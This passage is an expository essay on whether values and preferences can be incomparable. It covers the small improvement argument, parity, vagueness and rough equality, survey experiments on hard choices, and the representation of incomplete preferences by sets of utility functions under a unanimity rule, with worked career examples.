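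A utility function can represent an agent who would not give up a friend for any sum of money. Let keeping Eve's friendship and gaining no money have a utility of 1, and let losing it and gaining n million dollars have a utility of 0.5 × n/(n + 1). Losing the friendship for one million then has a utility of 0.25, and for nine million 0.45. An agent with this function refuses every offer, as Chang's account requires, because each additional million adds less utility than the last and the total never reaches 0.5.

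Suppose an agent with the same utility function must choose between nine million dollars without Eve and a gamble that gives her a 40% chance of keeping Eve and otherwise leaves her with neither. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.4, so she takes the money. This may be reasonable, but it means that she will give up some chances of keeping the friendship for money, even though she would never sell the friendship itself. If the chance were above one half, she would prefer the gamble to any sum. So a person can refuse to sell a friendship at any price without violating completeness or continuity.

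Emphatic comparability does not explain the indignation. Someone who thinks an object is too valuable to sell may say so without feeling insulted by the buyer. Chang may be right that a million dollars is better than a friendship with the butcher, but many people would still find it shabby to accept that sum from a stranger for agreeing to snub the butcher. This reaction fits a norm against treating a relationship as something for sale, since it can't come from thinking that the friendship is worth more. That norm is the part of Raz's argument that does not depend on incomparability.

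### Experiments on refused trade-offs

Raz's argument starts from a claim about how most people respond to certain offers, and psychologists have studied similar responses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001) proposed that the difficulty of a trade-off depends partly on whether the goods involved are commodities, currencies or noncommodities. Commodities are things people appropriately buy and sell, and currencies stand in for them. Noncommodities include things that people can't transfer, such as pain, and things that lose some of their value when traded, such as friendship. Participants had a significant tendency to choose noncommodities over both commodities and currencies, and they found choices between noncommodities and currencies the easiest. Beattie and Barlas interpret this as evidence that people follow a rule in these cases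 rather than calculating how much of one good is worth how much of the other.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge others who make such trade-offs. They described a hospital administrator who must decide whether to spend money on saving a child's life or on other hospital needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he decided to save the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

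These experiments support Raz's claim that people treat some exchanges as forbidden. Tetlock's findings also suggest that people object to the weighing itself, not only to its result, which fits the idea that some norms exclude certain reasons. But people's responses don't show that the goods are incomparable. Beattie and Barlas's participants tended to choose the noncommodity, as one would expect if they thought it better, whereas believing that two goods are incomparable gives no reason to prefer either. Following a rule doesn't show that comparison is impossible either, since a person may adopt the rule because the comparison is so obvious that she need not repeat it.

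*A comparabilidade do íntrinseco e do superior*, a commentary that draws on microeconomics, argues that options are always comparable and only seem otherwise because of biases and framing effects. The experiments don't establish this either. People who refuse to sell a friendship but accept a better job far away may be responding inconsistently to two descriptions of the same loss, or they may care, as Raz thinks, about the difference between the two choices.

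These choices are also easier than the choice between a legal and a musical career. Most people could quickly answer the billionaire, but someone choosing between the two careers may think for months and still have no answer.

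## Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Raz argues that the legal and musical careers are not equally good, because slightly improving one would not make it better than the other.

### The small improvement argument

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) sets out this reasoning in steps and calls it the small improvement argument. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with a slightly higher salary, and B the musical career. Each comparison concerns how good the options are as careers for this person.

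1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is neither better than B, nor worse than B, nor equally good.

Step 4 relies on the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. If A and B were equally good, we could replace A with B in premise 2 and conclude that A+ is better than B, which contradicts premise 3. The same principle applies to weights. If two sacks weigh the same, adding a spoonful of sugar to one makes it heavier than the other. If it doesn't, the other sack must have been slightly heavier to begin with. Premise 1 rules out the corresponding conclusion about careers, that B was slightly better than A.

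Chang insists that the improvement must make the option better in the respect being compared. Some versions of the argument add an arbitrary sweetener, such as a dollar or a beach vacation. If premise 2 is about getting an extra dollar and premise 3 is about the goodness of careers, the argument equivocates. A higher salary avoids this problem because salary is part of what makes a career good.

The argument is older than Raz's book. The statistician Leonard Savage used a similar test in 1954 to tell preference from indifference, and in 1958 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version that he attributed to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa used it against the completeness axiom in 1974. These versions concern preferences, while Raz's concerns value. But if an agent's preferences follow her judgements about what is better, she will have a preferential gap wherever the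 premises about value are true.

The conclusion rules out three relations but leaves open whether some other relation holds between A and B. Raz infers that they are incomparable, which requires the further assumption that there is no fourth relation. Chang calls this assumption the trichotomy thesis. Anyone who wants to avoid incomparability must therefore reject either a premise of the argument or the trichotomy thesis.

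### Ignorance

The philosopher Donald Regan holds that once we have specified two things well enough to ask about their value, either one is better or they are precisely equal. On this view premise 1 or premise 3 must be false, and ignorance could explain why people accept both. Suppose the legal career is worth 60, the higher salary adds 1, and the chooser knows only that the musical career is worth between 50 and 70. She can't tell which career is better, with or without the raise. Since she doesn't know whether A is better than B, she isn't entitled to premise 1, which says that A is not better.

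Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons. Someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie may judge that neither tastes better to her right now. If she adds whipped cream to the pie until it definitely tastes better than it did, she may still judge that neither dessert tastes better. Chang thinks that she isn't missing any information, because all that matters is how the desserts taste to her. The same can be true of more serious choices, such as between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

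This reply is weaker than it looks, because two pies are easier to compare than a pie and a sorbet. Chang makes the improvement large enough to notice against the plain pie, but it may still be too small to notice among the many differences between pie and sorbet. Someone who explains the case by ignorance can therefore accept Chang's description of the tasting. But they must also say that one dessert tastes better to the person, or that the two taste exactly equally good, even though the person can't detect this while eating both. It isn't clear what would make such a hidden fact true.

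For choices over which people lack this kind of authority, Chang argues that they need practical certainty rather than knowledge. A commuter who is fairly sure that she turned off the kitchen lights has no reason to go back and check, but she would need to be much more confident that she hadn't left her baby in a hot car. Similarly, someone can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither of two careers is better and that they aren't equal. Chang admits that this is harder when the stakes are high, as they are with careers, and her argument about these choices is partly an extrapolation from the desserts.

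### The logic of "better"

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend Regan's conclusion differently, arguing that it follows from the logic of comparatives, whether of "good", "funny" or "hairy". Their principle is that if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The condition excludes nonsensical comparisons. The square root of two isn't as tall as itself, so the principle doesn't require us to compare its height with the Eiffel Tower's.

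Defenders of comparability rely mainly on inferences that seem valid. If someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. If the two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Yet the inference seems safe, even with made-up adjectives whose meaning nobody knows. It doesn't seem safe with relations that clearly leave some pairs unrelated. If a carburettor isn't part of a computer, we don't infer that the computer is part of the carburettor.

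Someone who believes in incomparability could answer that people who use comparatives assume the things are comparable, and that the inference is safe only on that assumption. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditionals. Someone who says "if Ryan's Ferrari broke down" assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But someone who says "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A-minus" doesn't seem to assume that the papers are comparable, since a listener who doubted that they were would not object.

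This is good evidence about how people reason with comparatives. But people also find the three premises of the small improvement argument plausible, and they can't be right about both. Dorr and colleagues say that their opponents have to explain why speakers would make such a systematic mistake. One possible explanation is that most pairs people compare are comparable, so the inference rarely leads them to a false conclusion. But that would not explain why the inference also seems valid with invented words.

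Dorr and colleagues also argue from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't, which limits how far incomparability can extend. Suppose that one legal career is good and a slightly worse one isn't. If a musical career is good, it is better than the worse legal career. If it isn't good, it is worse than the better one. So it can't be incomparable with both. Risberg and Carlsson reply to the arguments from this principle in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024). In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from comparability and concede that opponents may treat these as more reasons to reject it.

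### Incomparability and vagueness

Those who believe in incomparability usually point out that goodness has many dimensions. Cleverness does too. Hans Kamp, a philosopher of language, imagined that Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems. People count both abilities as signs of cleverness but have no rule for weighing one against the other. Keynes made a similar point about comparing the probabilities of scientific generalizations, and Sen about comparing the inequality of income distributions. If nothing favors one way of weighing the dimensions, it seems arbitrary to insist that Smith is cleverer, that Jones is, or that they are exactly equal.

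Kamp added that neither is cleverer "before any decision has been made" about the weights. This suggests that cleverness may be vague, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Raz distinguishes incomparability from indeterminacy. If two careers are incomparable, it is not true that one is better or that they are equal. If their value is indeterminate, it is neither true nor false that one is better or that they are equal.

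John Broome argues that the hard cases involve vagueness. He uses a "standard configuration", which compares one fixed option, here the musical career, with a series of legal careers that differ only in salary. Suppose that a legal career is clearly worse than the musical one at $50,000, clearly better at $500,000, and neither clearly better nor clearly worse between $100,000 and $200,000. If only one legal career fell in this middle zone, it would be equal to the musical career, but Broome asks what is true when the zone contains many. In a zone of *hard* indeterminacy, it is false that the legal career is better and false that the musical career is better. In a zone of *soft* indeterminacy, neither claim is true or false.

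Broome rules out hard indeterminacy with his collapsing principle, which states that for any x and y, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose the zone between $100,000 and $200,000 is hard. "Better" is vague, so there should be salaries just above the zone, such as $201,000, at which it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. At that salary it is false that the musical career is better, because it was already false at $200,000. The collapsing principle then implies that the legal career is better, so it cannot be neither true nor false that it is. A hard zone would therefore need a sharp edge, at which one extra dollar makes the legal career better. Broome thinks "better" has no such edges and concludes that the zone is soft.

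The collapsing principle has several counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues describe a bronze statue that someone is enlarging by soldering a crown on top. The original bronze weighs 100 kilograms and the crown 5. Halfway through the soldering, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue, so it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than 100 kilograms. It is false that the statue is lighter than 100 kilograms, so the principle implies that it is heavier. By the same reasoning, the statue must be lighter than 105 kilograms. But it can't weigh something in between, since nobody thinks only part of the crown belongs to it.

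Some philosophers have tried to repair the collapsing principle, but the vagueness theory doesn't need it. If it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, then premise 1 isn't true, and the small improvement argument does not establish its conclusion. Defenders add that the theory is the simplest one available, because everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, and we shouldn't introduce incomparability or new relations if vagueness can explain the same cases. Without the collapsing principle, however, the theory no longer rules out a hard zone with blurred edges, and shows only that no one has yet proved that such a zone exists.

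Chang has two objections to explaining hard choices by indeterminacy. First, if the indeterminacy is in the meaning of words, it is the wrong kind of thing to explain them, since someone agonizing over two careers isn't worrying about how to use the word "better". Second, wherever the indeterminacy lies, if it is indeterminate what a person should do, she may settle the question any way she likes, so the choice wouldn't really be hard. Broome's partial answer is that the zone of indeterminacy may be wide and a great deal may depend on choices within it, whereas James Griffin, who also explains these cases by vagueness, seems to have thought it narrow and unimportant. A choice can then be very important even though reason doesn't settle it, and that may be enough to explain why people agonize.

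### Rough equality

Derek Parfit imagined a jury that must choose between two poets and a novelist for a literary prize. The First Poet and the Novelist seem equally deserving, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but it doesn't seem to follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. Parfit concluded that the First Poet and the Novelist are only *roughly* equal, meaning that neither is worse than the other, but something can be better than one of them without being better than the other. This doesn't imply that they differ by a small amount or that the choice between them is unimportant. Griffin proposed something similar.

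Parfit later called this imprecision, and it is easiest to understand when one thing is clearly better than another. Achieving a lifelong goal contributes much more to a good life than a gourmet meal does, but it would be absurd to say that it contributes 6.4 times as much. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang explains Parfit's idea as a difference that has a size but no unit to measure it. Two things whose difference has no exact size could also be roughly level.

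Chang accepts imprecision but doubts that rough equality is a kind of equality. If it were, two roughly equal things would each be at least as good as the other. The First Poet would then be at least as good as the Novelist, and the Novelist at least as good as the Second Poet. By transitivity, the First Poet would be at least as good as the Second, which is false. So this interpretation keeps completeness only by giving up transitivity. Chang concludes that imprecise equality is a fourth way things can compare. Another objection is that the definition of rough equality mentions three items, while "better" and "equally good" relate only two.

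### Parity

Chang's fourth relation, parity, is meant for things that are good in different ways. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but their creativity was too different for them to be equally creative. She argues that we can still compare their creativity. In her defense of this claim, known as the chaining argument, she reasons step by step from an easy comparison to a hard one.

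Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that runs from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang holds that between two very different items, "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability" if they were comparable before. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, so he is comparable with each sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The small improvement argument shows that Mozart and Michelangelo are not related by "better", "worse" or "equally good", so they must be comparable in some other way.

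According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have questioned whether Chang's argument is sound. It resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but if we apply this rule often enough, a single grain counts as a heap. Comparability might also end somewhere in the series of sculptors without ending at any obvious point. Chang also has to accept that a small improvement can change how two things compare. Mozart is better than the first sculptor but not better than Michelangelo, so somewhere in the series he stops being better. If a slight improvement can turn "better" into "on a par", a defender of incomparability may ask why it can't turn "better" into "incomparable". Chang's answer depends on the intuition that so small a change doesn't stop people from being able to compare two things.

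Other critics accept that some things are on a par but deny that parity is a new basic relation. Joshua Gert, for example, argues that we can define it in terms of better, worse and equal. Parity is intransitive, since A may be on a par with B, and B with A+, although A is worse than A+. This does not show that parity is unintelligible, though it may seem strange for a way of comparing things, because "next to" is intransitive too.

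In her doctoral thesis, Chang denied that any bearers of value are incomparable, because she counts parity as a way of comparing them. Dorr and colleagues still list her among those who believe in incomparability, since they call two things comparable only if one is at least as good as the other. The maximizing model's completeness axiom requires this of every pair of options, so options on a par violate it just as incomparable ones do. Chang thinks the difference between parity and incomparability matters for how a person can rationally choose, and in particular for whether the person can create reasons by committing to one of the options.

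### Clumpy values

Nien-hê Hsieh keeps the usual three relations and suggests that some values are clumpy, meaning that they sort things into groups instead of ranking them finely. Exam grades work this way. Two essays may both deserve a B, and correcting a spelling mistake in one leaves it with a B. If goodness as a career is clumpy, the legal and musical careers may belong to the same clump and be equally good. A small raise leaves the legal career in the same clump, so it isn't better than the musical one.

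On the simplest version of this view, premise 2 is false because the raise makes the legal career better paid but not better as a career. This is hard to believe, since salary was supposed to count toward the goodness of careers, and anyone choosing between two legal careers that differed only in salary would have a reason to take the better-paid one. The view also implies that a tiny raise lifts a legal career at the edge of a clump above every other career that was its equal. Grades work this way, but teachers draw the line between a B and an A for convenience, and it isn't obvious that value has such lines.

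### Permissible preferences

Anderson explained goodness in terms of what it is proper to value. Wlodek Rabinowicz, developing a suggestion of Gert's, applies the same idea to comparisons. On his analysis, x is better than y if and only if reason requires people to prefer x to y, and the two are equally good if and only if it requires indifference. They are on a par if and only if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

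Suppose reason permits just two rankings of the careers:

- A+ above A, and A above B
- B above A+, and A+ above A

Both rankings put A+ above A, so A+ is better than A. They differ on how A and A+ compare with B, so each of those options is on a par with B. All three premises of the small improvement argument are then true. Reason does not require everyone to rank B in one particular way against A or A+, but someone who adopts either ranking has complete preferences and can maximize utility.

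The analysis also allows for more relations than Chang's four. Someone who compares x and y can prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent, or have no preference. Each attitude may be permissible or impermissible, which gives sixteen combinations, or fifteen without the one in which no attitude is permissible. Four of the fifteen count as parity, since parity requires only that both preferences be permissible. If the only permissible attitude is to have no preference, the options are incomparable. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz have since used the whole class of permissible rankings to treat these relations as matters of degree, so that an option can come close to being better if nearly all the rankings favor it.

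Dorr and colleagues object that Rabinowicz's analysis breaks the connection between "better" and "at least as good as". Ordinarily, if x is at least as good as y and y isn't at least as good as x, then x is better. For Rabinowicz, x is at least as good as y if people must either prefer x or be indifferent. Now suppose that reason permits people to prefer x or to be indifferent, but permits nothing else. Then x is at least as good as y, and y isn't at least as good as x, but x isn't better because nobody is required to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. Dorr and colleagues think it shows that his analysis is wrong, though one could keep most of the analysis by defining "better" slightly more broadly.

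### Which explanations keep completeness

The completeness axiom concerns preferences, but the corresponding question about value is whether one career must be at least as good as the other.

| Explanation | What holds between the careers | Is one at least as good as the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One of the usual three relations, but the chooser can't tell which | Yes |
| Incomparability | No positive relation | No |
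| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which of the three relations holds | Yes on some theories of vagueness; on others this is neither true nor false |
| Rough equality | An imprecise kind of equality, or a fourth relation | Yes if it is a kind of equality, but transitivity then fails; otherwise no |
| Parity | A fourth relation | No |
| Clumpy values | Equality | Yes |
| Permissible preferences | Reason permits either preference | No, but each person's own preferences may be complete |

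The answer for the vagueness theory is mixed because philosophers disagree about whether "either it will or it won't" holds in vague cases. Many say that a man with thinning hair is either bald or not bald, even if it is indeterminate which. On a similar view, one of the careers is at least as good as the other, even if it is indeterminate which. Dorr and colleagues accept this logic, so their principle is compatible with much vagueness.

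All these explanations fit the initial puzzlement over the careers, so we need other judgements to tell them apart. If the chooser is ignorant, more experience should usually help her to rank the options. If values are clumpy, people who think carefully should deny that the raise makes the legal career better. If either preference is permissible, someone who prefers music should think that someone who prefers law is not making a mistake. If the matter is vague, people should hesitate to say outright that neither career is better, and they should be willing to settle it arbitrarily. Incomparability and parity are much harder to tell apart by such judgements, because both imply that all three premises are true.

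### Survey experiments

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested whether ordinary people judge as the small improvement argument predicts. They recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to a hard or an easy comparison. In the first study, 99 people made the hard comparison, between careers as a lawyer and an artist, and 97 made the easy one, between careers at two law firms. Each person said whether the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They then compared the options again with two extra holidays added to the first, and finally compared the first option with and without the holidays.

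Of the people who at first thought neither law firm was better or worse, 85% chose the firm with the extra holidays. Of those who at first said the same about careers in law and art, 79% still did after the holidays were added. A second study used a one-dollar improvement and compared a hard choice, between going out with friends and doing sports, with an easy one, between two fitness clubs. Of those without a preference, 60% stayed undecided in the hard case, while 77% chose the improved club in the easy one.

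These differences are large, but few participants accepted the whole argument. Only 42 of the 99 began by saying that neither law nor art was better or worse. Of these, 33 said the same after the improvement, and 20 of the 33, about a fifth of all participants, also said that a legal career with the holidays was better than one without. The other 13 saw no difference between the two legal careers, as the clumpy view would predict, although they may have thought two holidays too trivial to count. In the second study, 71% of those who stayed undecided accepted premise 2.

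Messerli and Reuter describe people who give all three answers as violating transitivity. But these people violate a principle stronger than ordinary transitivity, that if A+ isn't better than B, and B isn't better than A, then A+ isn't better than A. Someone can reject this principle and still hold that whenever x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z, in which case her ranking is incomplete but not circular.

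Messerli and Reuter also take their results to refute Regan. But Regan's claim is about how things compare, and many people could be mistaken about that. Messerli and Reuter argue that ignorance doesn't explain the results, because people know well enough what it is like to go out with friends or do sports. Even so, someone could be so unsure which she prefers that it would take much more than a dollar added to one option to settle it.

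A third study tried to test for incomparability. Of 155 people, 71 said that neither a career as a lawyer nor one as an architect was better than the other. Messerli and Reuter asked them how many extra days of holiday, from 0 to 21, it would take for them to choose one career, and how important holidays were to them. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, the choice would depend on the holidays alone, so people who cared more about holidays should need fewer of them. The average answer was about nine days, and it did not correlate significantly with how important people considered holidays (r = −0.07). Messerli and Reuter conclude that people regard such careers as roughly equal or on a par.

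That conclusion is premature, because they count options as strictly incomparable only if no improvement could make them comparable. Raz's argument doesn't need this, because A can be incomparable with B even if a much better version of A would be better than B. The scale also gave people no way to answer that no number of holidays would be enough. And if the careers were on a par, we might still expect people who love holidays to need fewer of them, so the missing correlation is a puzzle for both theories.

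In a follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) found that most people gave the pattern of answers that violates the stronger principle only when the choice was important. Most people also thought it appropriate to use a random procedure even in hard cases. Chang rejects vagueness partly because it would make it rational to settle hard choices arbitrarily, but this doesn't seem to trouble most of the people they asked.

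## Representing incomplete preferences with several utility functions

If some people have preferential gaps, no single utility function describes their preferences exactly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that one may doubt whether a person can always say which of two alternatives she prefers. They thought that a theory without this assumption would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They considered such a theory more complicated and less satisfactory than their own, and did not work it out.

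### Aumann's one-way utility function

The mathematician Robert Aumann took up the problem in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom, because it is hard to accept even as an ideal. His example is someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery that gives coffee with a 75% chance and tea otherwise. If the chances are reversed, she prefers the lottery. She may be unwilling to say more precisely what chance of coffee would make her indifferent, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to.

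Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without completeness. Under suitable conditions there is still a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever lottery a person prefers. But one lottery can also have a higher expected utility than another when she has no preference between them. Suppose tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0. If cocoa has a utility of 0.5, the function fits everything the cocoa drinker has told us, since the two lotteries have expected utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. But it also implies that she is indifferent between cocoa and a lottery with a 50% chance of coffee, which she never said. A utility of 0.4 for cocoa fits just as well and moves that chance to 60%. So neither function on its own shows which options she has a preference between.

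In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that two of his theorems needed stronger assumptions. One was false as stated, but it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or if his version of the continuity axiom is strengthened.

### The unanimity rule

We need more than one utility function to preserve the gaps in a person's preferences. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) found the conditions under which a set of functions fully represents those preferences. The prizes must form a compact metric space, as any finite set of prizes does, or the set of all amounts of money from zero to a million dollars. The person must find every lottery at least as good as itself, and her preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence.

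Her preferences must also satisfy a form of continuity that does not require a break-even point. Suppose that one sequence of lotteries approaches L and another approaches M. If she finds each lottery in the first sequence at least as good as its counterpart in the second, she must find L at least as good as M.

Her preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for any lotteries L and M,

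L ≽ M exactly when EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with the function u. This is the unanimity rule. She strictly prefers L to M if no function ranks M higher and at least one ranks L higher. She is indifferent if they tie on every function, and she has a preferential gap if some functions favor L and others favor M. If her preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

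The cocoa drinker's set might contain a function for every utility of cocoa from 0.25 to 0.75. When the chance of coffee is 75%, the lottery is worth 0.25 on every function and cocoa is worth at least that much, so she prefers cocoa. When the chance is 60%, the lottery is worth 0.4. Cocoa is worth more than this on some functions and less on others, so she has no preference.

Economists already used a special case of the unanimity rule to rank gambles for money. If U contains every continuous function on which more money is never worse, the rule ranks one gamble above another only when everyone who likes money would accept that ranking. It ranks an even chance of $50 or $100 above an even chance of $0 or $100. But it doesn't rank an even chance of $0 or $100 against a sure $40, because cautious people would prefer the $40 and bold people would prefer the gamble.

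The proof appears in an earlier, pseudonymous version of the paper, Manolo Sr.'s *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002). Replacing lottery M with lottery L shifts some probability from certain prizes to others, for instance ten percentage points from coffee to cocoa. The axioms imply that whether a shift is an improvement depends neither on its size nor on the rest of the lottery. They also imply that two improvements made together are an improvement. The improving shifts therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. For any shift outside such a cone, a flat surface through the cone's tip separates the two. Each of these surfaces corresponds to a utility function under which the outside shift lowers expected utility and no improving shift does. So whenever she does not find L at least as good as M, at least one function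 ranks L below M. U is the set of all these functions.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Two sets do so if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone once we add all the constant functions. We can therefore multiply any function by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing the others, and we can add any mixture of functions already in the set. This means we can infer little from the number of functions. Each function also has its own arbitrary unit, so a score of 3 on one does not mean the same as a score of 3 on another.

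The economist Truman Bewley developed a parallel theory in 1986 for people whose beliefs are incomplete. His agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and she prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility on every distribution. Suppose that holding an outdoor concert has a utility of 10 for her if the day is dry and −10 if it rains, while canceling has a utility of 0. If she believes only that the chance of a dry day is between 0.4 and 0.6, the concert's expected utility lies between −2 and 2, and she has no preference. If a forecast narrowed the range to between 0.55 and 0.6, she would prefer to hold the concert. More information may not, however, settle a preference that is incomplete because of a person's values.

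### Two careers and a range of weights

Suppose that the legal career scores 8 for money and 4 for fulfillment, while the musical career scores 4 for money and 8 for fulfillment. If the weight on money is w, a career's total is

w × money + (1 − w) × fulfillment.

Suppose also that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. Each weight gives one utility function, and the set contains all of these functions. A raise then increases the legal career's money score to 8.5.

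| Weight on money | Law (8, 4) | Music (4, 8) | Law with the raise (8.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Music scores higher when the weight is 0.4, and law scores higher when it is 0.6, so the chooser prefers neither. She is not indifferent either, because indifference would require the careers to tie at every weight, not just at 0.5. The raise improves the legal career at every weight, but law still scores lower than music at 0.4, by 5.8 to 6.4. So all the premises of the small improvement argument hold.

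A large enough raise settles the choice. With a money score of 10, law ties with music at a weight of 0.4 and scores higher at every greater weight, so law is better under the unanimity rule. Above 10, law scores higher at every weight. If law's money score fell to 6⅔ or below, music would be better. The gap therefore covers the scores between 6⅔ and 10.

These limits reflect the trades that the chooser would accept. At a weight of 0.4, a point of fulfillment is worth 1.5 points of money, and at a weight of 0.6 it is worth two thirds of a point. She will give up a point of fulfillment for 1.5 points of money but not for half a point, and she has no settled view about offers between two thirds of a point and 1.5 points. We could find the range of weights by asking her about such trades, much as we measured u(B) for an agent with complete preferences by asking one question about chances.

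Giving each career only a range of totals leaves out too much to compare them correctly. Law and music would both have the range 5.6 to 6.4, and law with the raise would have 5.8 to 6.7. If one career is better than another only when its whole range is higher, a rule that Gert adopted, law with the raise is no better than law without it. If it is enough for both ends of the range to be higher, law with the raise is better than music. The unanimity rule avoids both mistakes because it compares the careers at one weight at a time.

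A single function of Aumann's kind also leaves out too much. Manolo Sr. obtains one by rescaling functions from the set and adding them up. If we add the functions for 0.4 and 0.6 without rescaling, the sum ranks careers as the function for 0.5 does. It ranks law and music equally, and the slightest raise puts law ahead. Tripling the function for 0.6 before adding doesn't change the chooser's preferences, but the sum then ranks careers as the function for 0.55 does, which puts law ahead even without a raise.

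The unanimity rule also allows a chooser to prefer a gamble to an option without preferring either of the gamble's prizes to that option. If a career in arts administration scores 5.9 for both money and fulfillment, its total is 5.9 at every weight. Law's total is only 5.6 at one end of the range and music's is only 5.6 at the other, so the chooser prefers neither to arts administration. But she prefers a coin toss between law and music to arts administration, because the toss has an expected utility of 6 at every weight. This can't happen if her preferences are complete and satisfy the axioms, because arts administration would then be at least as good as each prize, and so at least as good as the toss.

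### Pareto ranking

Pareto ranking is another way to avoid choosing weights, on which one option beats another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the career example, this amounts to allowing every weight from 0 to 1. The raise still improves the legal career, but no raise could make it better than music. A legal career that scored 1,000 for money and 7.9 for fulfillment would still not beat music, because it loses when money has no weight.

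Pareto ranking leaves far more pairs unranked than most people would. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025), a paper about AI systems that pursue several objectives at once, gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in some respect, so neither Pareto-dominates the other, but nobody would find the choice hard. Pareto ranking also can't distinguish indifference from having no settled preference. One shopper might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another has no settled preference, but the Pareto ranking of the two bundles is the same for both.

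A narrower set of weights makes these distinctions. If no permissible weight lets a piece of cake outweigh millions of lives, the unanimity rule ranks the options as everyone does. But a narrower set requires more information than Pareto ranking, which needs only the order of the options in each respect. A weight of 0.4 means nothing until we know how large a point of money is compared with a point of fulfillment. A pluralist who thinks that fulfillment has no units may therefore say that the example assumes much of what she denies. The theorem does not assume it, since it derives the utility functions from preferences over whole options and lotteries. But it also doesn't guarantee that those functions are weighted sums of scores for separate values.

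### What the functions stand for

The theorem does not determine what the functions in the set represent. On Rabinowicz's view, they would represent the ways of ranking careers that reason permits. His original account used only the order in which people prefer things, but he later suggested treating a preference as the difference between how much a person favors each of two items. In each permissible state of mind, a person then favors each career to some degree, much as a utility function assigns each career a number. The set therefore describes the value of the careers rather than any one person's preferences. This reading also supports the coin toss, because reason requires people to prefer whatever ranks higher in every permissible state of mind.

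If the case is one of vagueness, each function is instead a way of making "better career" precise. It is then true that the raise improves the legal career, because this holds however we make the phrase precise, but it is indeterminate whether law is better than music. Many theorists of vagueness think that completeness holds in such cases, so the same set of functions can represent values that leave some careers unranked and values that rank every career but leave the ranking vague.

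The vagueness reading also makes the edges of the set look artificial. In the example, a legal career is better than music if its money score is 10, but not if it is 9.99. If "better" is vague, there should be no exact point at which this changes. A defender can call the edges an idealization, and no one believes that an ordinary person's utilities have exact values either. But anyone who rejected a single utility of 0.65 as too precise now has two equally precise numbers in its place.

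Third, the set might describe a committee within one person. Manolo Sr. mentions decision makers who consist of several agents, such as a coalition in a bargaining game, and whose preferences can be described with one utility function per member. Similarly, part of the chooser might give money a weight of 0.6 and another part 0.4, and she might form a preference only when neither part objects. Both parts would vote for the coin toss over arts administration. But it isn't clear why each part should have a veto, since real committees also vote by majority and strike bargains. This reading also treats each part as a perfect maximizer, so it still relies on the maximizing model. And we can't tell from her preferences how many parts she has, because adding a hundred members with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would change none of them.

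Someone who explains hard choices by ignorance treats each utility function in the set as a hypothesis about the chooser's true weight. If her expected weight is 0.5, any raise should make her choose law, so the apparent gap in her preferences was only a failure to do the calculation. The other readings don't justify averaging the weights, because they imply no true weight for her to be uncertain about, unless vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance.

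### Parity, incomparability and plural values

A philosopher who thinks the two careers are on a par and one who thinks they are incomparable can use the same set of utility functions. The theorem uses only facts about which lotteries the chooser finds at least as good as which others, and the two philosophers agree about these because both accept every premise of the small improvement argument.

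We can't identify parity by checking whether at least one function in the set ranks two options equally, because every gap passes this test. If one function puts L ahead by a and another puts M ahead by b, then b times the first plus a times the second ranks L and M equally. The uniqueness theorem lets us include this sum in the set. For law and music, the function with a weight of 0.5 is a mixture of this kind.

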